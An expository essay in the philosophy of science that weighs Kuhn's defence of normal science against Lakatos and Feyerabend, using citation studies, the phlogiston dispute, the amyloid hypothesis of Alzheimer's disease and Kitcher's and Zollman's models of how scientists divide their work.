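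Kuhn replied that whether one theory dominates depends on which scientific community is being considered. He now defined a community as the specialists in one narrow subject, typically about a hundred people or fewer. The discovery of oxygen, for example, was a revolution for chemists, but most mathematical astronomers could just add one more gas to the list. On this definition, physicists as a whole could disagree about matter for centuries while each group of specialists took one view of it for granted.

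Lakatos described normal science as a research programme that has achieved a monopoly. He thought that complete monopolies had been rare and fairly short, and that scientists should not want them. In his example, Niels Bohr's programme for the quantum theory of the atom was in serious trouble by 1924, when Louis de Broglie proposed that particles of matter behave like waves. The rival programme that grew from this idea soon replaced Bohr's. Kuhn would say that the crisis prompted the alternative. Lakatos called the timing mere coincidence, and wondered what would have happened if de Broglie had published in 1914.

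Judging by the physics, an earlier start would have been possible but much harder. De Broglie proposed that a particle of mass m and speed v has the wavelength λ = h/(mv), where h is Planck's constant. Suppose an electron's wave must fit exactly round its orbit, so that it joins up with itself.

1. The length of an orbit of radius r is 2πr, so a whole number n of wavelengths must equal 2πr.
2. Substituting for λ gives nh/(mv) = 2πr.
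3. Rearranging gives mvr = nh/(2π).

The last line is the rule that Bohr had assumed in 1913 to get the right orbits for hydrogen, and explaining it was one of the best early arguments for waves. In 1914, when the rule was a year old, an explanation of it would have impressed few physicists. Ten years of work on Bohr's programme turned it into a rule that any new theory had to explain. The wave theory therefore gained a good deal from the dominance of the programme it replaced, although this doesn't show that it needed all ten years.

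Lakatos conceded some points to Kuhn. He sympathised with a physicist whose successful work is interrupted by vague metaphysical theories that lead to no new facts, and he saw some value in having at least a few people push a programme as far as it will go.

Kuhn had said that solving puzzles distinguishes science from other activities. Feyerabend replied that professional safebreakers also solve puzzles, take the current theory of safes for granted, and blame themselves when they fail. He argued that science differs from safebreaking in its aim, which Kuhn had not specified. Feyerabend also doubted that Kuhn could defend normal science as the best route to revolutions, because Kuhn held that the theories before and after a revolution are often too different to compare directly. If so, Kuhn could hardly say that revolutions make things better.

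Feyerabend accepted one half of Kuhn's view, that scientists should choose the most promising theory and stick to it despite considerable difficulties. He called this the principle of tenacity and defended it on the grounds that theories improve and that the other sciences needed to test a theory may lag behind it. Testing Copernicus's astronomy, for instance, required a theory of how telescopes and eyes work, which nobody had yet developed. But scientists who follow this principle can no longer drop a theory just because it conflicts with the facts. They need another theory that makes the old one's difficulties more obvious and promises to solve them, so they also need proliferation.

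Paul Feyerabend concluded that scientists solve puzzles within established theories and work on the conflicts between theories at the same time. He wrote that physicists in the middle third of the nineteenth century had at least three incompatible bodies of theory: mechanics, a theory of heat that made no mention of atoms, and the electrodynamics of Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell. The conflicts between them led to relativity and quantum theory. Most physicists may have kept solving small puzzles, but in his view the minority who worked on the conflicts produced the progress.

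This seems right about physics as a whole, but the three theories began with different subjects, and nobody developed them to compete. They came into conflict only after specialists had made them precise. For example, Maxwell's equations give light a definite speed, while in Newton's mechanics the speed of anything depends on how the observer is moving. Physicists could not have noticed that conflict while electrodynamics was still a loose set of ideas. Feyerabend's minority therefore depended heavily on the puzzle-solvers he mocked.

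### Facts and values

Kuhn thought he and Popper differed only slightly, mainly over research strategy. Both accepted that scientists must work within some framework and should defend a theory when critics first attack it. Popper wanted scientists to look constantly for a theory's weak points, while Kuhn thought that in a mature science most of them should wait until the weak points appear. In 1968, Lakatos had described the clash as one over central intellectual values, with consequences for moral and political philosophy.

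Both descriptions are partly true. How often one theory dominates a speciality is a factual question, and much of the disagreement about it disappears once people say how large a speciality is. Whether anomalies usually come from puzzle-solving or from rival theories is also factual, and the cases of Mercury and Brownian motion suggest that the answer varies. But Popper disliked normal science partly because he thought universities ought to teach people to criticise, whatever the effect on the rate of discovery. Feyerabend went further and held that the happiness and full development of each person is the highest value. If somebody proved that science moves fastest under a single theory, Lakatos would have to change his advice, but Feyerabend could reply that faster progress wasn't worth restricting people's development.

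The historian L. Pearce Williams told both sides at the symposium that they hadn't collected enough evidence. He pointed out that between 1870 and 1900 researchers mapped the spectra of the elements with increasing precision and refuted very little, which fits Kuhn's account. Faraday's published papers look like puzzle-solving, but in his private notes he had been testing fundamental ideas about matter and force. Williams said nobody knew how many other scientists who seemed to be doing normal science were like Faraday.

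### When a leading scientist dies

Economists and sociologists have since found ways to measure dominance in thousands of fields at once. The two best-known studies measure the dominance of people and of papers, but neither measures rival theories directly.

In a footnote, Feyerabend mentioned Max Planck's remark that old theories disappear because their defenders die out. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a similar idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They found 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, and used software that groups articles by subject to identify the small fields each had worked in. They compared these fields, before and after the death, with similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive. The timing of an early death has little to do with the state of a field, so a difference that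 appears afterwards was probably caused by the death.

After a star scientist died, the star's former co-authors published about a fifth fewer articles a year in the field, while people who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more. The outsiders' additional articles drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars had been editing journals or sitting on grant committees when they died, so they could not have kept many outsiders away by rejecting their work. Azoulay and his colleagues concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge leading scientists in their own fields.

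This is good evidence that a dominant person can hold back useful work even without trying to. It is much weaker evidence about dominant theories, because the newcomers may have accepted all the star's central claims and only brought new methods or chosen new problems, which Kuhn would call normal science. The study also can't show that science as a whole gained, because the newcomers would presumably have worked on something else if they hadn't moved into the field. And it covers only the life sciences, where a field may depend more on the head of a large laboratory than in a subject like mathematics.

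### When a field becomes very large

In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans studied how the dominance of well-known papers changes as a field publishes more papers each year. They analysed about 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical and electronic engineering, a growing share of citations went to a small group of papers.

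| Papers published in a year | Share of citations going to the top 0.1% of papers | Share going to the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% |
| About 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% |
| About 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% |

The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in large fields. Chu and Evans measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and around 0 if one year's order is unrelated to the next year's. For the 50 most-cited papers, the correlation was about 0.25 in fields that publish 1,000 papers a year and about 0.74 in fields that publish 100,000. They suggest that researchers who face too many new papers to read rely on well-known ones instead, so a new idea rarely gets enough attention to spread.

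Kuhn could accept these figures and reject the conclusion that progress has slowed. He described normal science as highly cumulative work that doesn't aim at novelty, and researchers doing such work would be expected to keep citing the same central papers. Many very highly cited papers also describe methods, such as ways of measuring protein, which supporters of opposed theories can use equally well. A stable list of highly cited papers may therefore reflect a shared theory or just shared tools. Fields also tend to grow as they age, which makes it hard to separate the effects of size from those of age.

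Chu and Evans also found that papers in large fields are less disruptive, meaning that later authors are less likely to cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. The usual index of disruption is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, b the number that cite both it and its sources, and c the number that cite only its sources. If a is 60 and b and c are both 20, D is 0.4.

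Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli criticised this index in *The Disruption Index Is Biased by Citation Inflation* (2024). Reference lists have grown longer over the decades, and an author who cites more papers is more likely to cite one of the new paper's sources along with it. If 30 of the 60 papers in the example had each cited one of those sources too, a would be 30, b would be 50 and D would fall to −0.2, even though the new paper had influenced the same people. Some of the apparent decline in disruption may therefore come from changes in how authors cite. This criticism doesn't affect the figures for engineering, which don't use the index.

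## What is lost when one programme wins early?

Citation counts can't show whether the ideas a large field neglects are any good. Critics who think a programme won too early have to name a rival that scientists dropped and say what it would have achieved. The philosopher Hasok Chang has done this for phlogiston, a substance that most eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials released. Critics in Alzheimer's research make a similar complaint about the amyloid hypothesis, the idea that the disease is caused by a protein fragment that builds up in the brain.

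### What phlogiston explained

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl, who coined the word "phlogiston", held that everything that burns contains it. He thought metals contain it too, and lose it when strong heat turns them into a powder called a calx. Allchin explains in *Phlogiston After Oxygen* that chemists could get the metal back by heating the calx with something rich in phlogiston, such as charcoal. Stahl described how an ash forms on melted tin and becomes tin again if someone stirs in a little oil or tallow. According to the theory, a flame dies in a closed vessel because the air can take up only so much phlogiston. The science writer Philip Ball says chemists also used phlogiston to explain acidity, respiration and the growth of plants.

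Phlogiston theory held that a metal loses phlogiston when it turns into calx, so the calx should weigh less than the metal. But 100 grams of mercury, completely converted, produce about 108 grams of calx. Chemists had long known of such cases, and in 1772 Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau showed that metals in general gain weight in this way. A few people suggested that phlogiston was naturally light and buoyed up whatever contained it, but that was hard to reconcile with Newton's law of gravitation.

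Antoine Lavoisier heard of Guyton's result and began burning phosphorus and sulphur in closed vessels. Both gained weight while the air around them shrank. He first tried to explain this with both air and phlogiston, then suggested that air alone could explain it. In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated the calx of mercury and collected a gas that was several times better than ordinary air by his test of air quality, which he called dephlogisticated air. Lavoisier repeated the experiment and came to regard the gas, which he named oxygen, as a simple substance that combines with a metal to form its calx, which accounts for the extra eight grams.

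Supporters of phlogiston reasonably replied that a metal absorbs something from the air and also gives up its phlogiston. Henry Cavendish produced the neatest version of this reply in 1784. He thought that dephlogisticated air was water deprived of phlogiston, and that inflammable air, now called hydrogen, was probably water with phlogiston added.

| Change | Lavoisier | Cavendish |
|---|---|---|
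| A metal becomes a calx | metal + oxygen → calx | (B + φ) + (W − φ) → B + W |
| The two gases explode together | hydrogen + oxygen → water | (W + φ) + (W − φ) → 2W |
| Hydrogen turns a calx back into metal | calx + hydrogen → metal + water | (B + W) + (W + φ) → (B + φ) + 2W |

Every reaction in the table balances under both phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's oxygen theory. Cavendish wrote that it would be very difficult to decide between them by experiment, and he kept phlogiston because it explained the phenomena at least as well.

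### How good was the winner?

Lavoisier's theory had serious faults of its own. He thought that oxygen made things acidic, which is why its name means "acid-former". But nobody could extract oxygen from muriatic acid (now hydrochloric acid), which contains none, and by 1789 his ally Claude-Louis Berthollet had concluded that prussic acid contained none either. Lavoisier also believed that heat was a weightless fluid called caloric, and that a fire's heat came from oxygen gas, which released its caloric as it combined with the fuel. This made gunpowder hard to explain, because it burns without surrounding air and the oxygen in it is already solid.

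Chang (2010), in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, argues that historians dwell on the losing side's failures and pass quickly over the winning side's. He finds it difficult to say which theory fitted the evidence better. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2018), in *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791*, compare the rival accounts subject by subject, as they stood in 1790 and 1791, and find overwhelmingly in favour of Lavoisier's new chemistry. They accept that his theories of acids and heat were in difficulty. But his account of what substances are made of did not depend on either theory, and chemists could check most of it with a balance. His opponents had no agreed account of anything, and Priestley alone published several incompatible views of what oxygen was.

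The two sides disagree most directly about Cavendish's 1784 theory. Chang sees no contradictions in it, while Blumenthal and Ladyman argue that its account of calces doesn't fit its account of acids, and that no direct experiment supported its claim that the two gases already contained water. Their earlier paper, *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791* (2017), concluded that every main phlogiston theory of the period either reached an impasse or included something that other supporters of phlogiston could not accept.

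Blumenthal and Ladyman make the stronger case. The table shows that Cavendish could match Lavoisier on a few central reactions, but chemists in 1790 had to choose a theory for all of chemistry, and most chose Lavoisier's. Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, cites a count for France in which 45 authors had accepted the main claims of Lavoisier's theory by 1789, 24 more did so in the 1790s, and six held out.

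### What a surviving phlogiston theory might have done

Chang's main claim in *Is Water H₂O?* (2012) is that chemists should have kept both phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's theory, because each did well on problems that its own supporters cared about. This holds even if Lavoisier had the better theory in 1790. Chang thinks that with both theories, chemists would have made faster progress on energy and on the links between chemistry and electricity, and that phlogiston theories might have helped nineteenth-century physicists towards the photoelectric effect, cathode rays and radioactivity.

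Supporters of phlogiston said that metals resemble each other because they all contain phlogiston. Lavoisier's theory treated each metal as a separate element and gave no reason for the likeness. Chemists now say that metals resemble each other because they hold some of their electrons loosely, and that a metal loses electrons when it turns into a calx.

Kusch replies that there was no single phlogiston theory to keep. More than two dozen eighteenth-century authors connected phlogiston with electricity, but they didn't agree on what either was, and most of their ideas conflicted with those of Cavendish, Priestley and Richard Kirwan, the leading phlogiston chemists in Britain. The most respected expert on the connection, the Dutchman Martinus van Marum, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's chemistry suited his electrical research better. Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, notes that several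 prominent chemists identified phlogiston with hydrogen, a view that was fairly well established by the early nineteenth century. A phlogiston theory that survived would therefore probably have been about hydrogen, which leads less obviously to the electron. Hricko thinks the benefits Chang describes would have been unlikely, though he also holds that it would have been rational either to keep phlogiston or to drop it.

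Kusch's most ambitious argument is about trust. In the early 1790s several German chemists claimed that fresh calx of mercury gives off no oxygen, and that Lavoisier had used calx that had absorbed water from the air. When others found oxygen, the doubters replied that they had not dried the calx properly. The two sides couldn't agree on the result without agreeing on who had done the experiment well, and they judged that by the result. In 1793 Sigismund Hermbstädt broke the deadlock. He used some calx his opponents had sent him, worked in front of more than a dozen witnesses, some of them his opponents' students, and offered to send his opponents some of his own calx to check. Kusch concludes that even if the experiments alone didn't compel anyone to change sides, most chemists by then had overwhelmingly good reasons to trust Lavoisier's.

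That is a good argument for accepting the oxygen theory, but Chang asks whether a few people should have kept pursuing the phlogiston theory. A chemist could have trusted all of Lavoisier's measurements and still thought it worth finding out why metals are alike. The objections about what phlogiston theories contained weaken Chang's case more, because they suggest that those who continued would have been working on something else.

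Chlorine is a more concrete example of a possible loss. Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered the gas in 1774 and called it dephlogisticated muriatic (hydrochloric) acid. If phlogiston is hydrogen, he was right, since removing the hydrogen from hydrochloric acid leaves chlorine. Lavoisier's followers held that the gas was muriatic acid with oxygen added, and chemists generally believed this until Humphry Davy argued in 1810 that chlorine is an element. A stronger phlogiston camp might have corrected the mistake years earlier. But Blumenthal and Ladyman point out that Scheele thought oxygen was the basis of all acids, so he can't simply have meant hydrogen by phlogiston, and that other supporters of phlogiston didn't adopt his view of the gas. Johann Westrumb, for example, thought it contained water and the calx of manganese. Chemists could have got the correct answer from Scheele's theory only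 if they already knew which parts of it to ignore.

To show that a surviving rival would have saved time, a historian would need something like a reasonably well-supported group that kept working on phlogiston and reached a result before everyone else, or a promising experiment that somebody abandoned because phlogiston had gone out of fashion. Philosophers have since built a simulation based on the combustion dispute, but it can't supply that kind of evidence. The closest evidence comes from the few chemists who persisted. Priestley defended phlogiston until he died in 1804, and he had access to the newly invented electric battery, which should have been an ideal instrument for anyone who shared Chang's hopes. He reported in 1802 that he could not use it to decompose water that had no air dissolved in it. Davy, who used a battery to isolate potassium and sodium in 1807, briefly considered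 reviving phlogiston. Priestley was isolated and Davy soon dropped the idea, so the two cases are a weak test, but they are the only evidence there is, and they don't favour Chang.

The evidence for what rivals contributed before 1790 is much better. Lavoisier built his theory partly on discoveries that supporters of phlogiston made while trying to develop their own theories. Priestley isolated oxygen, and Cavendish found that hydrogen and oxygen form water and that nitrous acid contains two gases from the air.

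### The amyloid hypothesis as a programme

In Alzheimer's research, the neglected ideas still have supporters, and researchers can test them. John Hardy and Gerald Higgins gave the amyloid hypothesis its best-known form in a 1992 article. They proposed that the build-up of β-amyloid, a fragment of a larger protein, starts the disease and leads to tangles of a second protein called tau, the death of nerve cells and dementia. *In 2024, the amyloid-cascade-hypothesis still remains a working hypothesis* quotes Hardy's later recollection that the article took "possibly a week to write" and that he had meant it as a framework for research, not a definitive statement.

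The amyloid hypothesis had strong evidence behind it. Rare inherited mutations in the gene for the larger protein cause the disease in middle age, and people with Down's syndrome, who have an extra copy of that gene, develop it unusually early. The hypothesis also brought order to the field. Even a hostile review, *Inconsistencies and Controversies Surrounding the Amyloid Hypothesis of Alzheimer's Disease*, grants that the field previously had dozens of unrelated theories and no focus, which is close to Kuhn's picture of research on electricity before Franklin.

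In Lakatos's terms, the hard core is the claim that amyloid starts Alzheimer's disease. The best-known anomaly is that many people have amyloid without dementia. *Are current etiological theories of Alzheimer's disease falsifiable?* cites the Mayo Clinic Study of Aging, in which more than 60 per cent of people over 85 had significant amyloid but fewer than 10 per cent developed dementia. Supporters responded by changing the protective belt. Some proposed that small dissolved clumps of amyloid do the damage, rather than the visible plaques, and others that the damage takes decades to show.

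The review treats both changes as ways of shielding the theory from refutation. This seems too harsh on the time lag, which leads to testable predictions. If the lag is real, healthy people with amyloid should later develop dementia more often than healthy people without it, and they do. A real lag would also mean that treatment works better when it starts early.

For twenty years the treatments failed. Semagacestat, which blocks an enzyme that produces amyloid, left patients worse off than a placebo, and the manufacturer stopped its trials in 2010. Large trials of bapineuzumab and solanezumab, antibodies that bind to amyloid, reported no clear benefit in 2012. Verubecestat, which blocks another of the enzymes, failed in 2017 and 2018. *Controversial Past, Splendid Present, Unpredictable Future* quotes a failure rate of 99.6 per cent for Alzheimer's drugs, as critics often do. That figure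 comes from trials of all kinds of Alzheimer's drugs between 2002 and 2012, so it shows how hard the disease is to treat rather than how bad the amyloid hypothesis is.

### Two drugs that slow decline

Two later antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, remove plaques much more thoroughly. Their main trials, published in 2023, enrolled people with early symptoms and confirmed amyloid. Both trials measured memory and everyday functioning on an 18-point scale, where higher scores are worse.

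| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Length | 18 months | 76 weeks |
| Average worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Average worsening on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Reduction in worsening | 27% | 29% |
| Brain swelling on scans, drug and placebo | 12.6% and 1.7% | 24.0% and 2.1% |

If decline is steady, a person who has taken lecanemab for 18 months is about where an untreated person would be after 13. The difference of 0.45 points is smaller than the roughly one-point change that doctors can usually notice in a single patient. Most of the swelling caused no symptoms, but a few patients died of it or of bleeding in the brain. Donanemab worked better in people who had less tau in their brains and whose disease was presumably at an earlier stage, slowing their decline by about 36 per cent.

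By Lakatos's standard these results count as progress. Supporters had said the earlier drugs failed because they removed too little amyloid or came too late. That explanation led to a prediction that more thorough removal would slow decline, and two large trials confirmed it, so the explanation was more than an excuse. The results give less support to the programme's hard core. Someone who thinks amyloid is one contributor among several would also expect its removal to help a little, and would be less surprised that patients with hardly any plaque left continue to get worse.

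The defence of concentrating on one theory is that researchers learned from its failed trials how to run better ones. In solanezumab's first large trials, about a quarter of the patients with mild symptoms had no significant amyloid, so the drug could not have helped them. Later trials used brain scans or similar tests to exclude such people. Bapineuzumab's trials had revealed the swelling, and doctors learned to watch for it. Kuhn would have expected researchers to improve their trials before giving up the theory, because he thought scientists blame themselves when a puzzle doesn't come out. A field that had divided its money equally among dozens of theories might have run one failed trial of each and learned much less.

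### Did amyloid starve its rivals?

The journalist Charles Piller and others have described an "amyloid mafia" that, according to critics, dominated grant panels, journals and regulators' advisory committees and kept money from other ideas. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* describes this charge and reports that Zaven Khachaturian, who once directed Alzheimer's research at the US National Institute on Aging, thought the amyloid hypothesis had become an orthodoxy. Dennis Selkoe, one of its leading supporters, replied in 2025 that researchers had converged on amyloid because of the genetic evidence and trial results, not because anyone forced them to.

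Critics most often cite Piller's 2022 report that the US National Institutes of Health was spending about $1.6 billion a year on projects that mention amyloid, roughly half of its spending on Alzheimer's. That is an upper limit on spending in support of the amyloid theory, because a researcher who wants to show that amyloid is harmless also has to mention it. Even if the theory did get half, that would not be obviously unfair, since it has the best genetic evidence and the other half is a lot of money. The complaint that amyloid received too large a share is more plausible for the years before about 2015, when the total budget was several times smaller and rejected applicants had fewer other sources of funding.

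It is also unclear how many of the alternatives are rivals. *Controversial Past, Splendid Present, Unpredictable Future* notes that many of the proposed causes, from undernutrition to ageing cell membranes, are compatible with each other. Inflammation, for example, could be a separate cause or a step between amyloid and cell death. A real rival would deny that amyloid starts the disease. *Alzheimer Syndrome or Age-Related Dementia* describes one that lost ground, the older view that the dementia is part of ageing.

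Other approaches now get a good deal of attention. In the essay *Fallacies in Neuroscience*, a severe critic of the amyloid hypothesis is optimistic about new treatments because companies are testing more ideas that don't involve amyloid. An annual survey for 2025 counted 138 drugs in 182 trials, aimed at 15 disease processes. The results so far have been poor. In November 2025, two trials with about 3,800 patients found that semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug that some researchers hoped would work by reducing inflammation, did not slow the disease. The only drugs that American and European regulators had approved to slow Alzheimer's by the end of that year remove amyloid.

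The theory that infections contribute to Alzheimer's is the best test of whether neglecting a rival theory slowed progress. In 1991 Ruth Itzhaki in Manchester reported finding herpes simplex virus, which causes cold sores, in elderly people's brains, and she has often described how hard it was to get funding. Cheap drugs against the virus already existed, so somebody could have run a trial in the 1990s. When researchers at Columbia University gave one of them, valacyclovir, to people with early Alzheimer's and signs of past infection, the treated patients did slightly worse than those on placebo. The trial, which reported in 2025, had only 120 patients and doesn't exclude a benefit from earlier treatment, but it gives no reason to think that thirty years of neglect delayed a cure.

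Research on a related virus produced the opposite result. In 2013 the Welsh health service began offering a shingles vaccine to people born on or after 2 September 1933, while those born a week earlier could never get it. People born just before and just after the cutoff were otherwise almost identical. Pascal Geldsetzer and his colleagues reported in 2025 that vaccination reduced new dementia diagnoses by about a fifth over seven years. The vaccine had been on sale since 2006, so a field more interested in infections might have found this several years sooner. But the study covered all kinds of dementia, nobody knows how the vaccine produces the effect, and it may act through the immune system in a way compatible with the amyloid hypothesis.

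Grant records could provide more direct evidence. If reviewers held other ideas to a higher standard than amyloid, the non-amyloid projects that only just won funding should have turned out better, on average, than the amyloid projects that only just did. The funding agencies have the review scores, and the later publications are public. Critics have relied mainly on testimony from people whose applications failed, which can show that good researchers felt shut out but not how much their ideas would have achieved.

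## What do mathematical models of scientific communities show?

Some philosophers model scientific communities mathematically because nobody can rerun history with, for example, more supporters of phlogiston in the 1790s or more money for research on herpes and dementia in the 1990s. They invent a community of scientists, write rules for how its members choose their work and learn from each other, and calculate or simulate what happens. They can change one rule and rerun the model thousands of times, and they know which theory is right because they specified it in the model. But a result may depend on a rule that no real scientist follows.

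### Twenty researchers and two programmes

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) started much of this work. Kitcher imagined two theories in chemistry whose support stands at 51 to 49. If every chemist makes the sensible choice to work on the better-supported theory, nobody works on the other, which is almost as likely to be true. Kitcher asked how a ruler with complete control over the chemists would assign them.

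To illustrate his method, suppose twenty researchers can each work on one of two programmes, at most one of which can succeed. With n researchers working on it, the better programme succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−0.1n)), and the other with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−0.1n)). 0.6 and 0.3 are the chances the programmes would have with unlimited staff. The part in brackets rises from 0 towards 1 as researchers join, and each one adds about a tenth less than the one before. Because the programmes can't both succeed, the community's chance of success is the sum of the two probabilities.

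The best split is the one at which an extra person would add equally to either programme.

1. With n people on the better programme, this happens when 0.6e^(−0.1n) = 0.3e^(−0.1(20 − n)).
2. Rearranging gives e^(0.2n − 2) = 2.
3. Taking logarithms gives 0.2n − 2 = 0.693, so n is about 13.5.

In whole people, 13 and 7 is very slightly better than 14 and 6.

Kitcher then supposed that researchers care only about winning a prize, and that everyone on the successful programme has an equal chance of winning it. Each researcher's chance of winning is therefore their programme's chance of success divided by the number of people working on it.

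| People on the better and the other programme | Community's chance of success | Expected credit per person, better programme | Expected credit per person, other programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 0.519 | 0.026 | – |
| 18 and 2 | 0.555 | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| 13 and 7 | 0.588 | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.569 | 0.038 | 0.019 |

If all twenty scientists start on the better programme, one gains by switching, because a lone worker on the other programme can expect a reward of 0.029 instead of 0.026. A second also gains slightly by switching. A third would drop from 0.028 to 0.026 and therefore stays, so the community settles with 18 on the better programme and 2 on the other.

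Self-interest helps spread researchers across programmes because a crowded programme divides its credit among more people, which makes the neglected one more attractive. It doesn't produce the best split because researchers compare their shares of the credit, while the community's success depends on what each person adds. The eighteenth person on the better programme adds only 0.010 to its chance of success but can expect 0.028 in credit, most of which would otherwise have gone to colleagues. On the other programme the same person would add 0.023. Moving would help the community but slightly reduce the researcher's expected credit, so the researcher stays. In this example, self-interest produces about half of the improvement that the best split would bring.

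The ruler doesn't need to be very exact. Any split that leaves between 7 and 19 people on the better programme gives a higher chance of success than putting all twenty on it. How quickly the programmes respond to extra people matters more. If the number in the exponent is 1 instead of 0.1, a few people are enough to exploit either programme almost fully. The best split is then 10 and 10, and self-interested people split 14 and 6, which is almost as good (a 0.899 chance of success against 0.900). If the number is 0.01, each person makes so little difference that all twenty should work on the better programme. This last case resembles a field that depends on one very large project.

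Kuhn called it absurd to divide a profession among theories in proportion to their probabilities. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, this rule would assign about 13 people to the likelier theory and 7 to the other, whatever the exponent. That split happens to be right in the first of these cases but wrong in the other two.

Kitcher also considered programmes that achieve little until they have enough people. Suppose twenty people all work on the stronger of two programmes, and each programme needs six people to reach its full chance of success, which is 0.6 for the stronger and 0.3 for the weaker. On the curve Kitcher used, one person who moved alone to the weaker programme could expect 0.022 in credit, compared with 0.030 for staying. Nobody leaves, although moving six people would raise the community's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9. Two people who left together could expect 0.039 each,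 and others would then gain by joining them. Kitcher concluded that science can benefit when the head of a laboratory has enough authority to move a whole group into a neglected programme.

Kitcher also thought stubbornness could help science. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thought geology was better off for it.

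Real scientists rarely share credit equally. Under what sociologists call the priority rule, the first to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) explains the rule as a way of distributing effort among programmes, well suited to cases where a second discovery of the same thing brings society little extra benefit. The rule makes no difference in the example above, because only one programme can succeed. Where both can succeed, it makes the programme likely to finish second less attractive. That avoids some duplicated work, but it also draws people towards the leading programme, which was already too crowded in the example.

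Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objected that this defence of the priority rule assumes that findings will replicate, while the rule discourages scientists from trying to replicate them. Martin Ryle's early counts of radio sources, which were exaggerated, show why replication matters.

In Kitcher's main model, neither programme affects the other. Researchers on the second programme don't discover anomalies in the first or force its members to improve it. The second programme is useful only because the first may fail, so the model gives good reason to keep a rival as insurance against that failure, but it leaves out the other two benefits.

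His second model, about choosing between theories, gives the contest itself some value. A dispute ends well if one theory overcomes its anomalies and the other, after a fair trial, does not. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of the two theories, and p the chance that the true one overcomes its anomalies if enough people work on it. Having everyone work on the true theory is worth u₁, having everyone work on the false one is worth −u₁, and settling the dispute is worth the smaller amount u₂. If there are enough people for both theories, a split is better when

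pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁.

At 51 to 49, the right-hand side is only 0.02u₁, so even a small chance of settling the dispute justifies a split. At 90 to 10, it is 0.8u₁, and a split is rarely worthwhile. But Kitcher assumed that a community has to try both theories to settle the dispute, so the model can't be evidence for that claim.

### How long should disagreement last?

In Kitcher's model, researchers know how promising each programme is. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman 2007) uses a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to study researchers who have to find this out.

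In one model, doctors choose between an old drug, which they know cures half of all patients, and a new one. The new drug cures 50.1 per cent, but the doctors know only that the figure is either 50.1 or 49.9. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug and prescribes whichever drug seems better. After each round, the doctors update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. A doctor who prescribes the old drug produces no evidence about the new one, so if all of them switch to the old drug, they never learn that the new one is better.

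Zollman compared groups of three to ten doctors. In some groups everyone saw everyone's results, while in others the doctors formed a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results. He also tried every possible network of six doctors. The better-connected groups agreed sooner but were more likely to agree on the worse drug. When everyone sees the same unlucky run of results, everyone may give up the new drug at once. In a ring, only a few doctors see it, and the others keep prescribing the drug and can later persuade their neighbours to use it again.

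A well-connected community is faster if speed means the time it takes to agree, but if it agrees on the worse drug, it never adopts the better one.

In a second paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman found that strong initial opinions can have the same effect as sparse communication, because stubborn doctors keep testing a drug that others have abandoned. However, a community with both strong opinions and sparse communication may disagree indefinitely. Zollman concluded that disagreement is valuable only if it eventually ends.

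Zollman's historical example was the stomach ulcer. Some nineteenth-century doctors suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, while others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in stomach tissue from more than a thousand patients. According to the usual story, researchers then dropped the bacterial theory until the early 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall in Australia found the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. Zollman suggested that if fewer people had known about Palmer's study, somebody might have kept working on bacteria and found the cause earlier.

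The example doesn't fit the model very well. In the model, the evidence is misleading by chance, and more results of the same kind will correct it. Palmer used a stain that shows this bacterium poorly, so another thousand samples prepared in the same way would have misled people just as much. Somebody had to question the auxiliary assumption that the stain would show the bacterium, which is Duhem's problem again.

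The usual story may also be wrong. Bartosz Radomski, Dunja Šešelja and Kim Naumann searched the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's paper and reported in 2021 that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory. If so, hiding Palmer's result from some researchers would have made little difference. The case still shows that a field can neglect a correct theory for decades, but it is poor evidence that too much communication caused the neglect.

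The other difficulty is the size of the difference between the drugs. Suppose a doctor gives the new drug to 1,000 patients and would take fewer than 500 cures as evidence against it.

| True cure rate of the new drug | Chance that a batch of 1,000 patients is misleading |
|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% |
| 51% | 25% |
| 52% | 10% |
| 55% | less than 0.1% |

When the true rate is 50.1 per cent, nearly half of all batches are misleading, so giving doctors fewer contacts may help by keeping some of them from seeing those batches. At 55 per cent, very few batches are misleading, and having fewer contacts only slows doctors' learning.

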